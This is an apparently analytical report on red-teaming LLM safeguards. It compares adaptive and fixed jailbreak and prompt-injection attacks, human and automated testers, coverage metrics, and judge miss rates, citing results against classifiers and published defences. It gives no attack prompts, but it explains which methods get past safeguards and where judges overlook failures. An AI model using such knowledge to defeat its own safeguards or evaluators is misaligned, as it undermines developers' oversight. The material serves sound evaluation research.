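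Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that nobody should call a safeguard robust if any adaptive attack beats it. They also argue that no experiment can prove robustness, so the most testers can do is try as hard as possible to break a safeguard and fail. An attacker needs only one working method, so a defender has to show that none exists.

Adaptive attack may also reveal the rare failures that the rule of three handles badly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that if a powerful attacker tries to make a system fail and can't, that is strong evidence that it won't fail by chance either.

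These researchers assume that the attacker knows how the safeguard works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a system to stay secure even if everyone knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A developer can't easily replace a trained classifier, so by this standard, keeping its details private shouldn't count as protection.

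### Lessons from image classifiers

The argument comes from research on programs that recognise images. Changes too small for a person to notice can make such a program mislabel a picture. Researchers proposed many defences, but others usually broke them soon afterwards.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the program towards a mistake. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless without removing the mistakes. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the seventh partly.

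One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a more thorough one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to attack the full range of random changes, and accuracy fell to zero.

Another defence, which trains the program on altered images, kept 47% accuracy under the attacks, and the results did not contradict its developers' claims. Adaptive tests can therefore give credible evidence of robustness, though often less robustness than developers would like.

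Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is failing because of its own weaknesses, such as a simpler attack beating it or random guessing finding mistakes it misses. The same check is useful for PAIR. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, fixed templates needed less computing than PAIR on all nine models, which suggests that PAIR's results partly reflected its own limitations.

### How adaptive PAIR is

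PAIR adapts to the target's replies, but a standard PAIR run isn't tailored to a particular safeguard. The attacker model gets the same standing instructions for every target, which don't explain how the safeguards work or whether a refusal is likely to come from the model's training or from a separate classifier. PAIR is therefore adaptive in the broad sense but doesn't meet the stricter definition used by Athalye and colleagues, in which the attacker builds the attack after the defence is complete and uses knowledge of its design.

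Carlini and colleagues warn against running even the best existing attacks with their default settings, because their designers tuned them against older defences. Nasr and colleagues similarly criticise tests that run TAP, PAIR's descendant, on a small budget.

Their own results nevertheless suggest that adapting to replies accounts for much of an attack's strength. One of their attacks is a search in which, as in PAIR, a language model revises earlier attempts. They ran it against MELON, a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. The results for an open Llama model protected by MELON were:

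| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 23% |
| Search without knowledge of MELON | 76% |
| Search with full knowledge of MELON | 95% |

Without any knowledge of the defence, the search scored 53 points higher than the fixed attack, and using that knowledge added another 19. This gives some support to PAIR-style testing, although the search had up to 800 queries per case and richer feedback than PAIR's yes-or-no judge. The higher query limit probably explains only part of the search's strength, because in 26 of 28 combinations of model and defence, at least half of the successful searches finished within 90 queries, PAIR's default limit.

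Knowledge of the defence might matter more against a safeguard whose replies reveal little. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers details of every defence in the system.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to work. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and the researchers checked the successes by hand.

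Only two of the 12 defences were tested against jailbreaks. RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, failed on 98% of attempts with requests from HarmBench. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on examples of attacks, failed on 100%. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, and most of the filters among them were small classifiers. The results are a strong warning about published defences, but they don't show that the same attacks would beat the much larger safeguards around a leading chatbot.

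The results without an added filter show how misleading a fixed attack can be. MetaSecAlign in this table is a version of Llama that its developers trained to resist prompt injection.

| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |

A team that ran only the fixed attack would have reported no problem with GPT-5 Mini. It would also have concluded that the extra training made Llama seven times as safe, although the search showed almost no improvement.

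Human attackers did better than the search. More than 500 people entered a prompt-injection competition with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one of them beat each challenge. People collectively succeeded on all 29 scenarios that they and the search both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%.

The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

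Most individual submissions failed, but the group as a whole beat every challenge. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, under a stricter rule that also required the system to finish the user's own task.

### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic's classifiers are a well-known example of a defense that withstood its first human red-teaming tests and was later broken. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody got all ten questions answered with at least half the detail that an unsafeguarded model gave. Under a stricter rule that required similar detail, nobody got more than six answered.

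In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a later system. According to Anthropic's announcement, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another was borderline.

| | Bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
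| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Active testers | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The bounty tested a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so it wasn't practical to release. The challenge appears to have used the updated classifiers, which raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. The later break therefore doesn't show that anyone could have broken the prototype.

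It doesn't show that the updated system was weaker either. If testers in the bounty had found universal jailbreaks at the challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would have had about a 28% chance of finding none. The number of hours spent on the bounty is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Finding no universal jailbreak in the bounty was compatible with someone finding one after a few thousand more hours.

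People in both tests could change tactics, so this wasn't a case of a system that withstood fixed attacks and then failed against adaptive ones. But entrants in the public challenge could read Anthropic's new paper on how the classifiers worked, which left out some details for security.

Anthropic points out that its challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Entrants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. But a real attacker would have more than seven days.

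An automated test of the updated classifiers had also looked reassuring. Of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers on, compared with 86% without them. But the test gave little indication of how long a determined person would need to get past the classifiers.

The bounty's rule for success also limited what it could show if no one succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, since one that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter target because they were mainly concerned about non-experts, who would need reliable, detailed help with many steps. Their result is evidence about that threat, but not about an expert who needs one missing answer.

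*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack beat safeguards that had survived thousands of hours of human red-teaming.

### The UK AI Security Institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023 and found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This is the most consistent public evidence that specialists can break systems that look robust in developers' own reports.

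The same record also shows improvement. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, compared how long it took to get help with biological misuse from two models released six months apart. His team broke the earlier model in about ten minutes with a public attack they already knew, while the later one took over seven hours, roughly forty times as long.

The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of request. On one model, jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, but those for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. Davies attributes the difference to developers' investment in protecting a few dangerous subjects. General ability seems to matter much less. In a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a difficult science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

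According to a 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, the institute's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This is close to the earlier figure of seven hours for biological misuse, but the two figures can't show a trend because they concern different subjects and models.

Reporters also watched four of the institute's experts ask an unnamed chatbot for instructions for a biological weapon. The chatbot refused their requests but complied after they sent thousands of automated prompts. If the experts had tested it only by hand, they would have found no failure.

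Davies calls the time needed to find a jailbreak a rough measure. It depends on the testers as well as the target, and his team has developed more sophisticated attacks as safeguards have improved. With its earlier skills, the team might have needed more than seven hours to break the later model. An outsider without the team's experience might never have broken it.

### Whether a rising cost counts

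Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because it slows an attacker down. In their example, a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise don't think a defence offers real security if it can be broken with a few days of computing on ordinary graphics processors.

This view makes sense for an image classifier if the attacker has a copy and can work on it in private. It is less convincing for a chatbot on a developer's servers, where every attempt risks detection. Increasing the work an attack takes from ten minutes to seven hours of a specialist's time would also put off many casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they think filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

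So a safeguard can provide protection even if a determined specialist can beat it. But this doesn't make a PAIR search that finds no jailbreaks good evidence of that protection. The institute measured the increase in effort using people who changed their methods until they succeeded. If a standard search fails against both an easy target and a hard one, it can't show how much longer the hard one would take to break.

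### Whether unlimited attack can be a pass standard

A rule that no expert may ever jailbreak a system would have blocked the release of every system UK AISI tested, and it would give developers no way to decide when a safeguard was good enough. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence can work at all, not how hard it is to break. That is a sensible question for research, but developers can't use it as a rule for release.

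Carlini and colleagues make the more practical argument that defenders should state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and that anyone who claims to have broken the defence should stay within it. They argue that without reasonable limits, a claim of robustness is either impossible or very easy to disprove. A sceptic who answers every clean result by saying that a better attack would have worked is also making a claim that no test could disprove.

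Tests need limits, which is a good reason to reject demands for unlimited effort, but testers should still design attacks against the specific safeguard they are testing. A developer could explain the classifiers to the five people in the invented test and still stop them after 40 hours. The image defence that kept 47% accuracy also passed under a limit, because its threat model capped how far an attacker could change each pixel.

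### Whether a modest test still helps

Fixed attacks and standard searches can reveal weak systems with little effort. Carlini and colleagues consider surviving non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient for robustness, so failing them is informative even when passing them isn't. A known public attack broke the earlier of the institute's two models. FAR.AI's fixed attacks separated two models with low-effort universal jailbreaks from two with none.

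Modest tests can also rank systems correctly but give a wrong estimate of how much they differ. In the figures from Nasr and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini was the hardest of the four models to break under both the fixed attack and the adaptive search. MetaSecAlign did much better than Llama against the fixed attack, but only slightly better against the adaptive search.

MetaSecAlign's developers had trained it on similar attacks, which is when a modest test is least reliable. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A modest test is therefore most useful for ruling out weak systems when the developer hasn't trained against it. It can't show which of two systems is stronger if both pass.

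## Whether people and automated search find the same failures

The three views of a clean result disagree about whether people find failures that a PAIR search would miss, which is a factual question. If people can find only the failures that the search would also find, then the search's upper limit on the failure rate is informative about human attackers too, the minimum effort it implies for an attack roughly applies to them, and 40 hours of human red-teaming add little. If people find different failures, those failures remain after a clean search, and five people may not find many of them in a day. Sceptics who trust only adaptive attacks would then have a much stronger case.

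Success rates alone can't show whether people and automated search find the same failures. One method may succeed on more behaviours than the other because it finds the same weaknesses faster, or because it finds weaknesses the other never would.

### People against six automated attacks

The best-known comparison is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI. It compared people with six automated attacks, including PAIR, on 240 behaviours from HarmBench, using four copies of Llama 3 8B, each with a different published defence. Up to three experienced red-teamers tried each behaviour, for at most 30 minutes each and without seeing one another's attempts. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and a model judge both accepted it.

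| Defence | PAIR | Any of the automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 29.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, so that row is only a loose comparison. Still, CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attacks, but people broke it more often. Li and colleagues also found that some types of request, such as harassment, were harder for automated attacks than for people.

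On LAT, people broke 181 behaviours and the automated attacks broke 24, so people broke at least 157 that the automated attacks did not. The rates don't show how many of the 24 were among the 59 behaviours that people failed to break. It could be any number from none to all 24.

The human red-teamers could also hold a conversation with the model, while every automated attack sent a single message. Almost 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. People may have found these failures because they could hold a conversation, which a program can do too. Li and colleagues warn against reading the study as proof that human red-teaming is superior, and suggest a further experiment that limits people to one turn.

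The gap also depended on which automated attacks the team chose. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a language model writes between 1,000 and 10,000 candidate prompts and the most effective are kept. Although it sends only single messages, it reached 83% on HarmBench requests against the RR defence, where people had reached 51.7%. PAIR scored 22% in the newer test and 5.4% in the older one, so the two tests weren't equally hard. Even so, a better automated search might have found much of what only people found in 2024.

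Human red-teaming is also limited by the red-teamers' skill. Li and colleagues asked their red-teamers to get answers to 43 questions from a model trained to forget dangerous knowledge of biology. After 240 hours, their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than people had achieved against any of the four defences in the table. The researchers suspect the task needed specialist knowledge, which their red-teamers lacked.

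### Comparisons with scripts and stronger attackers

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found the opposite in data from Crucible, a public site where 1,674 people attacked language models in 30 challenges. Most challenges involved extracting a secret, so they weren't jailbreaks in the usual sense. People solved 69.5% of the challenges they took on when they used scripts and 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

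A script might not have helped the people who didn't use one, since people chose whether to write one, and those who could may have been more skilled. The researchers also had to guess who had used a script. They counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so their "automated" group partly consists of people who didn't give up. In just over half of the automated cases, the same person had also worked by hand.

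Both the people who used scripts and those who worked by hand solved 27 of the 30 challenges. In two of the three exceptions, the group that failed was small, with only two members in one case and four in the other. In the third, nine of about 16 people who used scripts succeeded, while none of about 17 who worked by hand did. The two groups mostly solved the same challenges, but they may have found different failures, because two people can solve a challenge with entirely different tricks.

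In the human competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second*, people broke every scenario that the automated search also attempted, so the search broke no scenario that people had missed. The paper adds that people consistently outperform automated methods in evaluations of leading models.

That claim dates from October 2025 and was soon out of date. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker of the same name that OpenAI trained for prompt injection. They tested it on scenarios from a competition in which people had attacked AI agents. GPT-5.5 without this training roughly matched the human red-teamers when allowed a single attack, and did better when it could try its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either the humans or GPT-5.5. It differs greatly from PAIR with an off-the-shelf model, as OpenAI used about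 as much computing on it as on some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs.

An automated search can succeed more often without finding more kinds of failure. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that in one training experiment, GPT-Red collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against only one defender. Wallace and colleagues trained the final version against a varied group of defenders to prevent this.

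The closest thing to a proper comparison is in *Render Before Reading*, where Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into pictures before a model reads it. They attacked it with two automated methods and with seven experts, who worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They then pooled every successful attack and replayed the pool against six of the study's ten models, with and without the defence. On banking tasks, the pooled attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 97.6% of the time with ordinary text and 9.5% with pictures. Pooling gives a good estimate of what a varied group of attackers can do together, but finding out whether the experts were needed would require comparing the pool with and without the attacks they found.

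None of this supports a general rule that either people or programs find more failures. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker can hold a conversation, how long it keeps trying, and how good the automated attacker is. PAIR at its default settings is weak on all three, so people working alongside it could find many failures it misses.

### One list of techniques, two ways of choosing

FAR.AI's comparison of random and expert attacks seems to support the opposite conclusion. The red-teamer's 500 variants produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while 1,000 random variants produced 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. The expert-chosen variants succeeded about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini.

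Yet the random and expert sets mostly did well and badly on the same models and domains. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of these two models and five domains by each set's average attack success. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively but didn't uncover different ones.

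The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the ten combinations come from only two models. If Grok were weaker than Gemini in every domain in both sets, but the domain orders were otherwise unrelated, the correlation would still average about 0.76.

A more serious problem is that both sets came from the same 67 building blocks. The red-teamer could choose which blocks to combine but couldn't add new ones, and had to spread the variants evenly over the same 23 core strategies as the random search. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody could follow up a promising reply. Neither set could reveal a weakness that needed a technique outside the list or a change of plan partway through an attack. The study shows that when the techniques are already supplied, expertise mostly adds speed and breadth. The expert's jailbreaks more often worked in three or more domains, while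 the random ones tended to work in one.

The GPT-5.6 Sol results show how much testing can miss. Neither of FAR.AI's two sets of attempts produced a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute's specialists, who had better access, had found some before OpenAI's final fixes. FAR.AI's two null results are nearly the same evidence, so they don't separately confirm that the model is robust.

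The same could happen in the invented test. If the five people have read the papers that shaped PAIR's instructions, they will spend most of their 40 hours trying the same kinds of attack as the search.

### What a test can cover

Whether a few hours of human testing can fill the gaps left by an automated search depends on what those gaps are. Testers use "coverage" to mean at least three things: which harmful requests they tried, which classes of attack they used, and which settings they tested, such as the language, the number of turns, and whether the target could use tools or receive images. A test can be thorough in one sense and very thin in the others. For example, a standard PAIR search over 100 behaviours covers requests fairly well, but it uses three styles of persuasion and one setting, an opening text message.

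For requests, Hu and colleagues replace the fixed list with written policies, each describing a whole category of harm. They combine 14 policies with eight languages, which gives 112 pairs, and have the attacker write 10,000 prompts for each. A pair counts as covered if more than 1,000 of the prompts succeed and differ enough from one another:

coverage = (pairs with more than 1,000 distinct successes) / 112.

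Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy that divides prompt injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Their program, AutoPI, writes an attack for every sub-technique and reworks the attacks that fail. They measure coverage as the share of classes or techniques that produced at least one success. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI covered more than 90% of the techniques, and no rival attack they tested covered more than 65%.

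A search with a higher attack success rate can have less of this kind of coverage. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study called ASPIRE, in which a search that stuck to what had already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. Hu and colleagues describe a related trade-off, in which a search with a fixed amount of computing can cover more policies by relying on a few very effective strategies, but what it finds becomes less varied.

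Both definitions count only successful attacks, so they are useless for interpreting a clean result. A test that tried all 132 sub-techniques without success has a coverage of zero, and so does a test that sent one unsuccessful prompt. Hu and colleagues note that a high score can mean either a good attack or an unsafe target. To interpret a clean result, readers need to know everything the testers tried, including what failed.

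Settings are the easiest kind of coverage to overlook, and the effect of changing one is hard to predict. The Microsoft team found image input easier to jailbreak than text. Zhang and colleagues found that models were between two and 300 times more likely to follow an instruction in text than a conflicting one in an image, which is why their defence works. They suggest the two findings differ because models are worse both at refusing harmful requests in images and at obeying instructions in them. So finding no failures in one setting isn't even a rough guide to another.

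The three kinds of coverage also multiply. Testing each of the 100 behaviours in the invented test with six classes of attack, in two languages, in single messages and conversations, and with text and images would require 4,800 combinations. Forty hours would allow 30 seconds for each. People therefore can't fill every gap that the search leaves, and the team has to choose which gaps matter most.

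### Why a missing class can only flatter the model

Damianakis and Psounis put the case for covering attack classes as a short inequality. Let C be the set of all classes, and let S be the classes that a test used. For each class c, let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target holds out against the best possible attacker limited to that class. A robust target has to withstand every class, so its weakest class sets its score:

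lowest R(c) among the classes in S ≥ lowest R(c) among the classes in C.

Suppose a chatbot resists persuasion in 90% of scenarios, disguised wording in 80% and a third class of attack in 40%. If its score is the lowest rate among the classes tested, a test of the first two gives 80%, and adding the third lowers the score to 40%. Adding a class can lower the score but never raise it. A test of some classes gives the same score as a test of all of them only if it includes a class with the lowest rate.

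This arithmetic gives only the direction of the error. Tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash cited by Damianakis and Psounis give an idea of its size. The model resisted an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but resisted in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one form of attack. The first attacker could have used that form too but evidently didn't use it enough. An adaptive search can therefore leave an available class of attack largely unexplored.

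Real test scores overstate robustness for two other reasons. R(c) assumes the best possible attacker in each class, and actual testers are never that good. An attacker can also switch classes between scenarios. If one class breaks half the scenarios and another breaks the other half, the target scores 50% against each class but 0% against an attacker who uses both.

The inequality also depends on the list of classes. A class nobody has thought of won't be in C, so a test that covers all of C may still miss it. People can contribute most here, because a tester can invent an approach that no taxonomy includes. If a search has already sent 9,000 persuasive prompts, an hour of human testing is probably more useful on a new class of attack than on more persuasion.

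### Estimating the failures that nobody found

If people and the search work independently, the overlap between the failures they find can indicate how many failures both have missed. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a search breaks 12 behaviours, people break 10, and six behaviours are on both lists. People found six of the search's 12, which suggests that they find about half of all breakable behaviours. Their 10 would then be half of the total, so the total is about 20. In general,

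estimated total = (found by search × found by people) / found by both.

Together they found 16 different behaviours, so about four remain to be found. If only two behaviours were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, and they would have found 20 of them. Low overlap therefore suggests that many failures remain unfound, though it also shows that the second method was worth running.

The method fails in the case that matters most here, when neither side finds anything, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The invented test is hardly better, because the search broke two behaviours and people broke none, which leaves no overlap. A standard correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives (3 × 1) / 1 − 1 = 2. That would mean the search has already found every failure, but there is too little data to support this estimate. People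 missed both failures that the search found, so there is no reason to think they would have noticed others.

The error is harder to detect when people and the search draw on the same ideas. Suppose a chatbot has 40 breakable behaviours, but published techniques reach only 20 of them, and both sides rely on published techniques. The search finds 12 of the 20, people find 10, and six overlap. The estimate is again 20, which leaves out the 20 behaviours that published techniques don't reach. The calculation looks just as it did when the two sides were independent, so nobody could spot the error from the numbers. FAR.AI's random and expert sets would have this problem, since they shared one list.

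Overlap can mislead for other reasons. Some behaviours are easy for both people and the search to elicit, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If people test only images and the search tests only text, the overlap shrinks and the estimate may be too high. The developer must also leave the target unchanged during testing, or a failure that the search found may be gone before people can find it.

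Competition data are especially hard to use in this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for another, and that a few skilled people probably influenced the results disproportionately. The number of successful attacks rose in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of failures to find, but many later successes may have reused earlier tricks.

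Testers also need a rule for deciding when two finds count as the same failure. Matching by behaviour is easy but ignores how the attack worked. Timm and colleagues compare two jailbreaks by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number that appear in either, leaving out any block common to all jailbreaks. Two jailbreaks that use five blocks between them and share three would score 0.6. A team could treat any pair above an agreed score as one failure, although this is harder for human attacks that aren't built from blocks.

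### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would need at least two human teams and two automated searches, all attacking the same unchanged target independently. Human teams differ in the failures they find, and so do runs of PAIR. A modest overlap between people and search is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, which is how much the two teams overlap with each other and how much the two searches do.

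Suppose two human teams and two automated searches each break 60 of 200 behaviours. Unrelated sets of that size would share 18 on average. Suppose also that the two teams share 40 with each other, as do the two searches. If each team also shares about 40 with each search, people and programs are finding the same failures. If the overlap between people and searches is only about 20, they are finding mostly different ones, and a search that finds no failures is weak evidence about what people would find.

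The experiment should also separate the effect of using human testers from the effect of the conditions they usually work under. All testers would be limited to single messages for a randomly chosen half of the behaviours and could hold a conversation for the other half. The automated testing should use both PAIR and an attacker trained for the job, since the results with GPT-Red suggest that the answer may depend on which one is used. Some of the behaviours should be unpublished, and the people who judge the replies and classify the attacks shouldn't know who or what produced each attack.

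If the teams tested only the most robust chatbot, all four lists of failures could be empty, so they should start with models that each method can break perhaps a quarter of the time and then move to harder ones. If the overlap between the failures found by people and by search falls as the targets get harder, a search that finds no failures would be the weakest evidence of robustness for the models most likely to pass it.

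At the rate Zhang and colleagues paid, two teams with 144 hours each would cost about $40,000 per target, which a large developer could easily afford. If the difference between people and search disappears once the search can hold a conversation, developers should improve their searches before hiring more testers. If it remains, human testers are finding failures that the search can't, and 40 hours of human testing is probably too few.

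## How often the judge misses a real failure

A jailbreak counts in a test only if the judge recognises it, whether a person or a program found it. Most tests use a model as the judge, because people would need days to read all 9,000 replies from a PAIR search. If the judge mistakes harmful replies for refusals, the target looks more robust than it is, and nobody can tell from the result.

### Two kinds of error

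A judge's false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags as jailbreaks, and its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of real jailbreaks that it fails to flag. Making a judge stricter about what counts as a jailbreak usually lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate.

A judge that suits an attack paper can be a poor choice for a robustness test. Researchers who publish a new attack should avoid false positives, which inflate its success rate, while a developer who claims that a model is robust should avoid false negatives, which hide its failures.

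Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges for PAIR on 100 replies, using the majority verdict of three expert annotators as the standard.

| Judge | Harmless replies flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7% | 51% |
| Rule from the GCG paper | 23% | 16% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 11% | 30% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 47% |
| BERT, a small classifier | 4% | 74% |

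These percentages are all consistent with a set of 43 jailbreaks and 57 harmless replies. If that was the makeup, Llama Guard missed 20 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged four harmless replies, while GPT-4 missed three and wrongly flagged nine. Chao and colleagues still chose Llama Guard because its false-positive rate was low and because anyone can rerun an open model. They describe that rate as the lowest, but BERT's was lower.

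That was a reasonable choice for a paper about an attack. But a team that copies the setup to show that its chatbot is robust will be relying on a judge that missed nearly half the jailbreaks. That estimate comes from only 43 jailbreaks, so the judge's true miss rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-fifths.

Testers also can't assume that a judge will make the same errors elsewhere. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, Llama Guard made the opposite error, marking many harmless answers as unsafe. Two newer judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% on two of the target models.

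### FAR.AI's check of its judge

Timm and colleagues compared the judge behind FAR.AI's leaderboard with human labels on 600 replies. The judge missed 23.6% of jailbreaks and flagged 2.3% of harmless replies. It uses GPT-5.4-mini to score how fully a reply complies, how relevant it is, and how much of a rubric of harmful content it contains. The judge counts a reply as a jailbreak only if it passes on all three scores. This keeps false positives rare, but one wrongly low score is enough for the judge to miss a jailbreak.

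| Domain | Harmless replies flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0% | 33.3% |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% |
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% |
| Cyber | 0% | 11.4% |

The judge missed real failures most often in biology, where FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreaks even on Grok 4.5. If the judge misses a third of successes, a variant that worked on all 72 requests would score 48 on average and reach the 54 needed to count as universal only about 8% of the time. These misses may therefore partly explain why the search found none. They can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge credited ten of the expert's biology variants against the older Grok 4.3.

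The overall miss rate also depends on how the team chose the replies. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team sampled roughly equal numbers of flagged and cleared replies. People found jailbreaks in 58 of the 206 cleared replies, or 28%. If the judge had flagged only a fifth of all the replies from which the team drew this sample, and 28% of the other four-fifths were jailbreaks, it would have missed about 54% of all jailbreaks.

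The team also checked 100 random replies from each of two more robust models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no jailbreaks. Because the sample contained no jailbreaks, the judge's miss rate on such models is unknown, even though their clean results depend on it most. The judge had cleared 198 of the 200 replies, and none of those was harmful. By the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of cleared replies from these two models were missed jailbreaks.

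Reviewers re-read the 84 replies on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They overturned 18 of the human labels, including those on all five GPT-5.5 replies first labelled as jailbreaks. This lowered the judge's miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. But re-reading only the disagreements can't raise an error rate, because reviewers never check the replies that the judge and the labeller both got wrong.

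### Correcting the limit for missed jailbreaks

Suppose the search breaks a behaviour with probability p, and the judge misses the break with probability m. The test then records a break with probability p(1 − m). The upper limit from a clean result applies to this smaller number, so

corrected limit = uncorrected limit / (1 − m).

If the search in the invented test had broken none of its 100 behaviours, the uncorrected limit would be 2.95%. Correcting for Llama Guard's 47% miss rate would raise it to 2.95% / 0.53, or about 5.6%. FAR.AI's miss rate of 23.6% would give 3.9%, and GPT-4's 7% would give 3.2%. The 5.6% limit also applies to PAIR's original result on Claude 2.1, where Llama Guard recorded no jailbreaks on 100 behaviours.

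The search in the invented test broke two behaviours, which raised the uncorrected limit to 6.2%. If both breaks were real failures, correcting for the judge's misses raises the limit to about 12%. The miss rate is uncertain, so a cautious team would use the top of its plausible range. For Llama Guard, the top is about 61%, which would raise the limit for a search that found no failures to 7.6%.

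This calculation assumes that the judge has one chance to detect each broken behaviour, and that missing one break doesn't make it more likely to miss the next. But a PAIR search continues after a missed success and may succeed again. If the search gets r harmful replies on one behaviour and the judge misses each independently with probability m, the chance of missing all of them is mʳ. With a miss rate of 47%, this is 22% for two replies and 10% for three, which lowers the limit to 3.8% and 3.3% respectively.

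Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. Suppose the judge never flags harmful financial advice, and ten of the 100 behaviours ask for it. The chatbot could comply with all ten every time, and the test would still report no failures. Its true failure rate on the list would be at least 10%, well above the corrected limit. Since the miss rate in FAR.AI's check varied from 11% to 33% between domains, testers should measure it separately for each category that matters.

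### When the judge misdirects the search

PAIR uses the judge's verdict to decide what to do next, so a mistake also affects later prompts. When the judge misses a success, the attacker model receives the working prompt with a score of 0 and tries to improve on it. The attacker can read the harmful reply and might recognize that the prompt worked, but it is instructed to treat the score as the measure of progress. If the miss happens in the first of a stream's three rounds, the attacker may use the other two to move away from a prompt that worked.

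False positives can also hide failures by ending the search early. If a person later rejects the flagged reply, testers should rerun the search on that behaviour with the remaining budget before counting the behaviour as a pass.

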